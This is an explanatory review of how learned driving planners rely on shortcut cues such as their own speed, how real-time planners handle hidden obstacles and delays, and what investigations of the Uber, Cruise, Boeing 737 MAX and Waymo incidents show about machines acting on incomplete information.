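AdaptiveAD scored 49.47 on Bench2Drive and completed 19.23% of routes, while VAD completed 16.91%. With the speed reading set to zero, AdaptiveAD's score fell by 60% to 19.91, while VAD's fell by 67%. The separation therefore reduced the reliance on speed, but most of that reliance remained.

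Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, change how VAD learns from correlated inputs. If cars ahead mostly brake at junctions, a planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and to react sluggishly when a car brakes elsewhere. Their method draws on a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here Y is the driving decision, S is what the planner sees, and Z is the context. The formula averages over contexts, weighting each by how common it is overall rather than by how often it occurs with s.

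In an invented example, half of all frames show a junction. When the car ahead brakes, the expert brakes 90% of the time at junctions and 80% elsewhere. When the car ahead does not brake, the expert brakes 70% of the time at junctions and 10% elsewhere. Junctions make up 90% of the frames in which the car ahead brakes and 30% of the rest, so the expert brakes in 89% of the first group and 28% of the second, a gap of 61 percentage points. Weighting junctions and other places equally, as in the full set of frames, gives adjusted figures of 85% and 40%, a gap of 45 points. Junctions therefore account for 16 of the 61 points, about a quarter of the apparent effect of the braking car.

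CausalVAD approximates this calculation inside the network. Before training, it groups the features of an existing VAD model into a few typical contexts. Added modules then estimate the part of each feature that is predictable from the context and subtract it. This can only correct for contexts that the groups capture.

CausalVAD scored 49.83 on Bench2Drive and completed 19.42% of routes, compared with 42.73 and 14.18% for the smaller version of VAD it builds on. On recorded drives, a zero speed reading raised CausalVAD's average path error from 0.54 to 4.80 metres, and the smaller VAD's from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. CausalVAD was more accurate with and without the zero reading, but its error grew about ninefold, nearly as much as VAD's.

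Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, change the training target. They argue that human paths contain quirks of driving style and small control errors, which a system then learns to predict from the scene. Their method replaces each point on the expert's path with the nearest point on the centre line of the chosen lane, unless no centre line is close enough. It also penalises planned paths that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users.

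The system scored 78.08 on Bench2Drive and completed 48.64% of routes, well ahead of the same architecture trained only by imitation. This is the strongest closed-loop result of the three, but it is only indirect evidence about copying, because better lane-keeping would also raise the score.

### Do language-based driving models escape the problem?

Some newer systems build on vision-language models, which process images and text together and can describe a scene before choosing an action. One of them, SimLingo, was the best camera-based planner in the closed-loop Bench2Drive comparison published by Löwens and colleagues, completing 66.8% of routes. This result shows that SimLingo reacts to traffic much of the time, but not that putting its reasoning into words improves its driving.

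One also cannot rely on a model's explanation to find out which cue it used. *CausalVAD* gives an example in which a vehicle cuts in and Senna, a language-based system, responds safely but attributes its action to low clearance under an overpass, a problem that did not exist.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether counterfactual reasoning makes such models attend to causes. They trained five models on traffic videos, many of which showed accidents. One version of each model had to write what would have happened without the cause before choosing to stop, slow down or keep its speed. The other version skipped this step.

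The extra reasoning made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% when the right action was to stop, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% when it was to keep going. The model also recognised 75.6% of the accidents, up from 60.9%, but correctly identified only 32.6% of the videos without one, down from 49.4%. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of video went from about 55% to 54%, so it reported accidents more often without getting better at telling which videos contained them. This average also stayed almost the same for three of the other four models, and rose by about four points for the fourth.

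Oh and Lee found no meaningful change in which parts of the images the models attended to. Hiding the object that caused an accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one. They conclude that the reasoning acts as a new, language-based shortcut. In ordinary driving data, models trained with counterfactual reasoning also made fewer sideways manoeuvres. Such manoeuvres were fairly rare in the test drives, so making fewer of them could by itself raise a model's score.

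The largest of these models had seven billion parameters, and in the main experiments the models made a single decision about a video. These experiments do not establish whether a system like SimLingo, which drives well in closed loop, still relies on its own motion.

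## Why do real-time planners run into dangers they could have allowed for?

Many robots and cars use a planner, a program that predicts where different actions would lead and picks the best one. A planner can respond correctly to everything in view and still cause a crash if it treats the space it can't see as empty.

Suppose a car approaches a blind crossing at 15 metres per second, and a parked truck hides everything more than 20 metres ahead. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop. If a stalled van comes into view 20 metres away and there is no room to swerve, the car hits it at about 8.7 metres per second, even if it starts reacting immediately.

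A planner that looks only one second ahead does worse. The car travels 15 metres in that time, so the planner finds no conflict until the van is 15 metres away, and the car hits it at about 11.6 metres per second. A longer horizon makes the crash less severe but can't prevent it, because the car would have to slow down before anyone could know the van is there.

The highest speed v that allows a stop within 20 metres satisfies 0.5v + v²/12 = 20, so v is about 12.8 metres per second. Driving those 20 metres at 12.8 metres per second instead of 15 takes about 0.23 seconds longer. Slowing down and speeding up again at a gentle 2 metres per second squared brings the total delay to about 0.4 seconds. If an hour of travel is worth $20 and a crash does $20,000 of damage, slowing down is worthwhile if at least one crossing in nine million has a van behind the truck.

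### Plan, act, replan

Many such planners use receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control (MPC). It repeats the same cycle several times a second:

1. Estimate the current state from the latest readings.
2. Search for the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps, subject to constraints such as "do not touch an obstacle".
3. Carry out only the first action in that sequence.
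4. Take new readings and plan again, with the end of the horizon now one step later.

*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, points out that the controller carries out only the first action of each planned sequence. It then replans, which lets it correct small errors before they build up. But each plan only has to be safe until it ends, so a danger just past that point doesn't affect the current action.

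A planner can run into avoidable danger even with a perfect view. A car might be driving at 15 metres per second towards a wall across an open road, with a planner that looks one second ahead. At 20 metres from the wall, the plan to keep going ends 5 metres short of it and passes every check, but the car has been unable to stop in time since it was 26.25 metres away. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes the inevitable collision set, the standard term for all the states, like this one, from which a collision is bound to follow.

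A planner has recursive feasibility if finding a valid plan now guarantees that it can find one at every later step. Engineers usually get this property by adding a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a chosen set of states. The set must be control-invariant, meaning that from any state in it, some permitted action keeps the system in it. A simple example is the set of states in which a car is stopped, because a stopped car can stay stopped.

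*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains why this works. Suppose the planner has a ten-step plan that ends in the terminal set, and the car carries out the first step. The other nine steps are still valid, and adding one action that keeps the car in the terminal set makes a new ten-step plan. The planner may find a better plan, but it always has at least this one, and the same reasoning applies after the next step.

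A small terminal set can be very restrictive. Suppose every one-second plan must end at a standstill, and a car takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It then has half a second to brake, so it can never exceed 3 metres per second. To drive at 15 metres per second, it needs a three-second horizon. Its sensors must also cover the distance it needs to stop, and *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) derives a minimum sensor range for this reason. Since braking distance grows with the square of speed, the car would need 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, more than three times the distance from 15.

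A larger terminal set could include every combination of speed and free distance from which braking stops the car in time. With that set and a one-second horizon, the car could drive at 15 metres per second on an open road. The set is easy to write down for a car braking in a straight line. For more complicated systems, *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) calls computing such a set extremely challenging, if not impossible. Some engineers therefore let the planner violate the terminal constraint but penalise it heavily for doing so. According to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025), they hope that a later plan will satisfy the constraint again, but they no longer have a guarantee.

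The guarantee also depends on an accurate model and on constraints that stay the same. A van that appears from behind a truck changes the constraints, so a plan that ended safely on an empty road may no longer end safely. The planner has to allow for the van before it appears. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) requires a car with a limited view to be able to stop within the free distance it can see, minus a safety margin. At the blind crossing, this rule limits the car to 12.8 metres per second, or slightly less with the margin.

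### Acting on an old observation

The rule about stopping within view doesn't prevent a crash if the planner leaves out the car's reaction time. The planner then calculates a stopping distance of 18.75 metres, which is less than the 20 metres in view, and approves a speed of 15 metres per second. The car again hits the van at 8.7 metres per second, although its sensors were accurate and the rule was sound.

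An old observation doesn't show the present state, so Anokin and colleagues supplement it with a list of the actions sent since then. If the delay is known and constant, the planner can treat the last observed state and this list together as an augmented state. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) explains that this turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. The same method works for slow sensors and slow actuators, because a constant delay in observing is equivalent to an equally long delay in acting.

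Suppose a car's latest image is half a second old and shows a wall 30 metres away, and the car was travelling at 15 metres per second when the image was taken. If the car has held its speed since then, the wall is now 22.5 metres away and the car needs 18.75 metres to stop, braking at 6 metres per second squared. If it has already been braking at that rate since the image was taken, the wall is 23.25 metres away and the car needs only 12 metres. The image is the same in both cases, so the planner needs the record of its own commands to tell them apart.

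The number of augmented states grows quickly with the delay. With 100 states and five possible actions, a three-step delay gives 12,500 of them, and a ten-step delay gives nearly a billion. Random delays are even harder to handle. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) notes that an agent may then receive no observation at one step and several at the next, so the model also has to track when each observation was made and how long it took to arrive.

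### When reasoning causes the delay

A language model that reasons before it acts delays its own actions, and the delay varies with how much text it writes. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this as action age, the time from an observation until the resulting action takes effect. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model observed the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to respond and the game advanced every 667. The snake moved down before the turn took effect, and the turn then led it into a deadly decoy.

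Pan and colleagues compared two models on 60 test tasks from six games. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model built to choose quickly between given options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each response, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, tested more directly whether models fail because they are slow or because the tasks are too hard. They built 100 small visual games that they could run at normal speed, slow down, or freeze while the model decided. In one, the model has to type a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The models saw only screenshots and acted with a mouse and keyboard.

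OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused. Delay therefore explains most of its failures at normal speed, though it failed a quarter of the games even without time pressure. Aggarwal and Welleck used copies of Astra to write and check the games, which could distort comparisons with other models but is less likely to explain the differences between speeds, since the games were otherwise the same.

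More reasoning helped little at normal speed. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to very high lifted its pass rate from 58% to 66% on versions of the games that did not require real-time action, but only from 8% to 9% on the originals. Wen and colleagues had found a similar problem in their real-time games, where the scores of agents that made long plans fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time limit tightened. One of these agents steered its snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was still reasoning about its old position.

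Several methods reduce the damage. Wen and colleagues ran two models in parallel. One reasoned without interruption, while the other acted at every step, using the latest observation and the first model's unfinished reasoning. Under the same tightening of the time limit, the pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. Schneider and colleagues measured separately how much their Snake-playing model gained from new observations that arrived while it reasoned. With these observations, its score rose from 0.56 to 0.94 under the loosest of three time limits but only from 0.55 to 0.60 under the tightest, perhaps because it had too little time to use the new information.

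Slow reasoning can also happen in advance. In tests by Pan and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures between games and wrote instructions for it, which raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code, Astra wrote scripts that monitored the screen and acted between its responses. One script found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Astra's pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%, although such scripts can only handle situations Astra anticipated.

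### Why fast approximations don't look first

Solving a POMDP exactly usually takes too long for real-time use, so designers simplify it. Common simplifications ignore the value of information, so even a planner with a fast computer and fresh observations may not slow down to get a better view.

One of them is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. It begins with an easier problem in which the agent always sees the state. Solving this problem gives a value, Q_MDP(s, a), for each action a in each state s. QMDP then averages these values using the agent's belief b:

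Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) × Q_MDP(s, a)

QMDP's average accounts for the agent's present uncertainty, but each value in it is calculated as if the agent will see the state from the next step onward, however little it actually learns. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that the result is an upper bound on the true value, so QMDP can overestimate that value but never underestimate it.

The pump example shows the effect of this optimism. One pump in ten has a hidden crack, and later losses count in full. Suppose the agent can also pause briefly, losing 0.5 units of reward and learning nothing.

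| Action | QMDP value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Run fast | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Run slow | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Inspect (loses 1.0) | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Pause (loses 0.5) | 9.1 | 8.1 |

An agent that could see the crack would have an expected value of 9.6, and QMDP ranks pausing above inspecting because it assumes that the agent will see the crack after any pause. But pausing gives the agent no new information, so it pauses again, and would go on pausing forever. If pausing were not an option, QMDP would choose to inspect, but only because inspecting postpones the decision. It would give the same value to an inspection that reported no result, because it places no value on the information itself.

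At the blind crossing, a QMDP planner would assume that the next camera image will show what is behind the truck, so it would have no reason to move sideways for a better view or to slow down before the last moment at which braking could still help. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) notes that such methods work quite well when the actions that earn reward also provide the necessary information. For example, a delivery robot that has to drive down a corridor anyway will find out whether it is clear.

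An even simpler method, certainty-equivalent control, acts as if the best estimate of the state were true. *Real-time Algorithm for Self-Reflective Model Predictive Control* (2016) notes that standard model predictive control works this way. If the most likely state at the crossing is "no van", a certainty-equivalent planner drives at 15 metres per second whether the chance of a van is one in a million or one in three.

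Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, explain that certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current estimates were correct, is optimal in a classic problem where the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the penalties are quadratic. Outside that problem, it is generally not optimal because it ignores the information an action will give the controller.

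The alternative is dual control, which *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) traces to work by Feldbaum in 1960. It treats every action as having two effects, one on the system and one on what the controller learns about it. Wang and colleagues study this with a very small model:

y = θu + e

Here u is the action, y is the observation, θ is an unknown constant and e is random noise with a variance of 1. If the controller chooses u = 0, it observes only noise and learns nothing about θ. More generally, if its estimate of θ has variance P before the action, the variance afterwards is P / (1 + Pu²).

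Suppose the controller should match its action u to an unknown value θ and loses (u − θ)² at each step. Its estimate of θ is 0, with a variance of 1. A certainty-equivalent controller chooses u = 0 and learns nothing, so it keeps choosing 0 and expects to lose 1 at every step. If it tried u = 1 once, it would expect to lose 2 at that step, but the variance would halve and it would expect to lose at most 0.5 at each later step. The trial lowers the total expected loss over ten steps from 10 to 6.5 or less, but raises the total over two steps from 2 to 2.5.

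A short horizon can therefore remove the reason to gather information, as discounting did in the pump example. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that a controller must plan at least two steps ahead to experiment in this way. Replanning does not solve this, because if every new plan ignores the value of information, the controller can keep putting off the observation it needs.

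### Planning around a blocked view

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, tested three planners on a simulated version of the blind crossing. A car drives along a single lane towards the crest of a hill at about 15 metres per second. As it approaches, the visible distance ahead falls from 50 metres to 15. The car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and replans every 0.2 seconds. With those figures, it needs about 25.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. To stop within 15 metres, it would have to be travelling at about 11.3 metres per second or less.

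All three planners looked five seconds ahead, which was long enough, but they differed in how they treated the road hidden beyond the crest. One checked its plans only against vehicles it could see, in effect treating the hidden road as empty. It therefore kept close to its target speed and couldn't stop when a stationary vehicle appeared over the crest.

Another version added a safety filter, a form of shield that checked each plan against vehicles that might be hidden. The filter changed nothing for the first two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a vehicle ahead. When the road was clear, the car sped up until the filter braked again. The filter prevented the collision, but the planner kept choosing speeds that the filter had to correct.

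The planner that Nyberg and colleagues propose accounts for the hidden road from the start. It looks for the best plan if nothing appears, but accepts only plans that would let the car brake safely if something did. In the experiment, the car slowed smoothly before the crest and stopped in time for the stationary vehicle. The experiment shows clearly how the planners differ, but it covers one simulated scenario on a single lane and assumes that the car perfectly detects everything in its line of sight.

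Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, tested a filter that adjusts a robot's commands to allow for obstacles it cannot see. The filter marks every area where an unseen obstacle could be and expands those areas over time, based on the obstacle's highest possible speed. It then changes the robot's command as little as possible while ensuring that a backup manoeuvre would stay outside the expanded areas. In a physical test with two small wheeled robots and a wall, a filter that ignored hidden obstacles reacted too late, and the robots collided. The new filter steered one robot away from the hidden area before the other appeared.

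Kim and colleagues also simulated 100 random layouts for each setting, in a square 30 metres wide with moving obstacles that could hide one another. A robot with limited steering completed its route in 86% of trials with 30 obstacles, and one with limited acceleration and braking completed its route in 70% of trials with 50 obstacles. These were the best results among the methods that strictly enforced all their constraints. The filter took less than 5 milliseconds per decision, while the slowest alternative took up to 187, so a planner can allow for hidden obstacles and still decide quickly.

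Kim and colleagues' filter failed in some trials even though they prove that it avoids every hidden obstacle its predictions cover. The proof requires the robot to have a valid backup manoeuvre each time it recalculates the hidden areas. In a dense crowd of moving obstacles, those areas can change abruptly and leave the robot without one. The proof also assumes continuous checking, while the software checks only at intervals. Trials in which the filter found no permitted action also counted as failures, even if the robot hit nothing.

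### The robot that never moves

Allowing for every hidden possibility can leave a robot with no acceptable way to move. Suppose a car has stopped at a crossing and needs to travel 10 metres to clear it, which takes about 3.2 seconds at an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. A hidden car travelling at 14 metres per second would cover 44 metres in that time, but a building limits the first car's view of the other road to 35 metres. If the planner assumes that the other driver will never brake, the car never sets off, and waiting doesn't help because the building still blocks the view.

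The planner can move if it makes a less pessimistic assumption. If the other driver reacts within one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the hidden car can stop in about 30 metres, which is less than the 35 metres in view. *Decision-theoretic MPC* similarly requires the visible distance to be long enough for an oncoming vehicle to pass or to slow down comfortably. Nyberg and colleagues also assume that hidden vehicles obey traffic rules. The resulting guarantees do not cover drivers who are speeding or looking at their phones.

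If the car edged forward to see more of the other road, it would rely less on other drivers to brake for it. If it could see 45 metres before entering the other lane, it could set off without relying on them at all. But a planner edges forward to see more only if it assigns value to gaining information, which QMDP and certainty-equivalent control do not.

Crowds create the same difficulty even without walls, because the planner can't observe where people will walk next. Suppose people stand in a grid, 5 metres apart, and each could walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second. After about 2.4 seconds, someone could have reached any given spot. A planner that must avoid every possible position therefore has no valid plan longer than that, even if the robot stays still. Shortening the horizon to two seconds may get the robot moving again, but only because the planner no longer checks where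 people could be later.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni et al., 2026) confirms that strict constraints based on cautious predictions can leave MPC without any valid plan. Its method adjusts safety margins according to how wrong its recent predictions of pedestrians have been. It treats the margins as penalties while searching for a plan, so it always produces a candidate. Before the robot moves, a separate check tests the candidate and a contingency manoeuvre against the margins. The paper reports a good balance of safety, success and efficiency in simulations and on a four-legged robot.

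*Following Is All You Need* (2025) avoids much of the prediction problem by having the robot follow a person who is already walking in a suitable direction. It is unclear how well such methods would work in denser crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations do not report how dense their simulated crowds were or test the robot at densities beyond those used in development.

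## What do accident investigations show about machines acting on an incomplete picture?

After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct what a machine had detected and which rule it then followed. They have done this for an Uber test car, a Cruise robotaxi and the Boeing 737 MAX, and they are now examining how Waymo's robotaxis behave around school buses. In each case, a rule that usually made sense caused harm or danger when information the machine needed never arrived, was lost or was wrong. Establishing whether training produced the rule is much harder.

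### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving software in the car, a Volvo, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

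The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between the two several times. It labelled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, then an unknown object, then a bicycle again.

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A single position doesn't show which way someone is moving, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to gather new positions, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. The car was 1.2 seconds from hitting her when the software first predicted that she would be fully in the car's path. The software had received the evidence it needed but hadn't kept it, like the pump controller whose alarm dropped out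 of its ten-step window.

At the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, travelling at 20 metres per second. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up to that rate by 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. If the software had correctly predicted the pedestrian's path even then, the car could have stopped in time, leaving about 0.4 seconds for delays.

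Under another rule, if preventing a crash required braking beyond those limits, the software suppressed braking for one second or until the operator took over. Meanwhile, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could have made the car brake violently for no reason.

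In Tempe, the pause lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. Instead, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little. The car was about 22 metres away when the pause began, so braking immediately within the original limits would still have led to an impact at roughly 35 mph. Uber later let braking force build up four times as quickly, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. By this arithmetic, the lost history mattered more than the pause.

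The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than either of these. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. If she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one a few months earlier. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid possible interference between the two radar systems.

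After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the pause, let the car brake hard to soften a collision, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had lowered its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary at the higher speed.

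### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with regulators.

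Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. To avoid it, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, which was about when the pedestrian landed in its lane. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before impact. A reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but when it planned the car's own path, it didn't account for the possibility that the two would collide. Exponent lists this as a contributing factor.

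The car drove on after hitting the pedestrian because its software got the point of impact wrong. The collision detection system located impacts using tracking data from the moment just before. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and the laser sensors that supplied this data detected little more than one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system therefore located the impact at the side of the car.

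Cruise's software would have triggered an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but the supposed side collision triggered a less drastic manoeuvre, pulling over to the outermost lane to get out of moving traffic. This is sensible after a scrape, but the car was already in the outermost lane. Its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

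A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. As in Tempe, the system had classified the pedestrian only intermittently. Exponent found that this did not affect the car's behavior after the collision, because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

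Kaelbling and colleagues warn against acting only on the most probable state, and their warning applies here. Suppose dragging a person is a thousand times worse than blocking a lane. The car should then stay where it is whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds one in a thousand, even if a side scrape is by far the most likely explanation. Exponent notes that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

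The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. The company said its cars might try to pull over when they should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise had already paused its driverless fleet. Autonomous Vehicle International reported Cruise's announcement that it had sent a software fix to its supervised test cars.

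Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Quinn Emanuel put the company's total driving before the accident at over five million miles. At Cruise's estimated rates, five million miles would have a 5% to 39% chance of including such a collision, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the problem. As in the trial with too few pumps, a record without one would have been weak evidence of safety. Engineers could have looked for the fault directly by placing a dummy low on the ground in front of a test car.

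### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automatic control involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes was conventional software, not a learning system. The aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when the measured angle was too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

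In October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not about to stall. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them. It did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

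The hidden state here was the true angle of attack, and the sensor reading was a proxy cue that had stopped tracking it. MCAS also did not take earlier activations into account each time it activated. The pilots' repeated corrections were evidence that something was wrong, but the software did not use them.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and does not activate MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. A difference that large shows that the reading is unreliable, though not which sensor is wrong. The software also allows only one activation for each episode of high readings and limits MCAS so that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Indonesian investigators also criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond and the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals, so reliance on a single sensor is only part of the explanation.

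### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled the software on more than 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025 because they could stop or slow down for such a bus and then drive past it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and that public schools in Atlanta recorded six.

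The NTSB has published preliminary findings on an incident that happened in Austin on January 12, 2026, after Waymo had installed its fix. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, though there was no crash.

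Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo car stopped and requested information before moving on, but it depended on an answer that could be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software gives a 90% probability that a bus is loading children, and that remote workers wrongly answer "no" for 5% of buses that are loading and correctly answer "no" for 95% of those that are not. After a "no", the probability that the bus is loading children is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%, which is still far too high for the car to drive past. The findings do not show how Waymo's software weighed the answer against what its own sensors had detected.

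Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo completed its fix in November 2025, so NHTSA has opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo told The Straits Times that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

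Waymo also claims that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). A count of violations can't test that claim without figures for how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met in Austin and how often human drivers there pass them illegally. In the January incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

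### Did training produce these rules?

Engineers wrote the rules that investigators examined most closely. Uber designed its software to suppress braking for one second and to discard an object's history when its label changed. Cruise's software assigned a severity to each collision and matched it with a stopping manoeuvre, and Boeing's engineers specified when MCAS should activate. None of the reports shows that an agent adopted such a rule because training rewarded it.

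Learned components may still have contributed. The NTSB describes machine learning as part of developing automated driving in general, and Exponent reports that Cruise used deep learning to predict how road users would move. Poor training data could explain why Uber's software kept changing the pedestrian's label. But a trained network giving an object the wrong label is a different failure from a trained policy ignoring hidden state. The wrong labels did so much damage in Tempe because engineers had written a rule that discarded useful history whenever a label changed.

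These accidents therefore can't establish how often policy confounding occurs in real systems, and they are not evidence that cars learn to copy their own motion. None of the investigations found that a low discount factor caused the harm. To show that training produced a harmful rule, investigators would need the training data and the score the system optimised, and would need to retrain the system with one of these changed to see whether the rule disappeared.

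The accidents show that a shortcut doesn't have to be learned. Programmers wrote one rule that suppresses braking to avoid needless emergency stops, and another that makes a damaged car pull over, which usually gets it out of traffic. Both rules can do harm when a fact they depend on is missing or wrong.

### Design errors, weak testing and poor supervision

Design errors explain some of these failures better than hidden state does. Uber's software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do this. Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of a lane. Fixing either error would not have required a new sensor or a longer planning horizon.

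Weak testing is another possible explanation. Uber's test cars had already driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and some operators reported meeting pedestrians who crossed away from crosswalks. Uber still had not made the software handle this hazard reliably. A test that sent a dummy with a bicycle across the road at night might have exposed the changing labels. Thatcham Research in the UK later ran a similar test on a standard Volvo of the same model, and the car's own emergency braking either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed.

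Human supervision also failed in Tempe and in the Waymo incident in January, but the software may still have contained a dangerous rule. In Tempe, an attentive operator, software that kept its tracking history, or Volvo's braking system might each have prevented the death. Which of these missing safeguards one calls "the cause" depends partly on whether one wants to improve operator training, software or the law.

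### How far the reports can be trusted

The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates, but it relied on Uber for the recorded data and for one of the simulations. Exponent also relied on information from Cruise and says it cannot guarantee that this information was accurate or complete. It did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software, and Cruise's overall safety systems and culture were outside the scope of its review. Redactions hide much of how the collision detection system worked, which makes Exponent's conclusions hard for outsiders to check.

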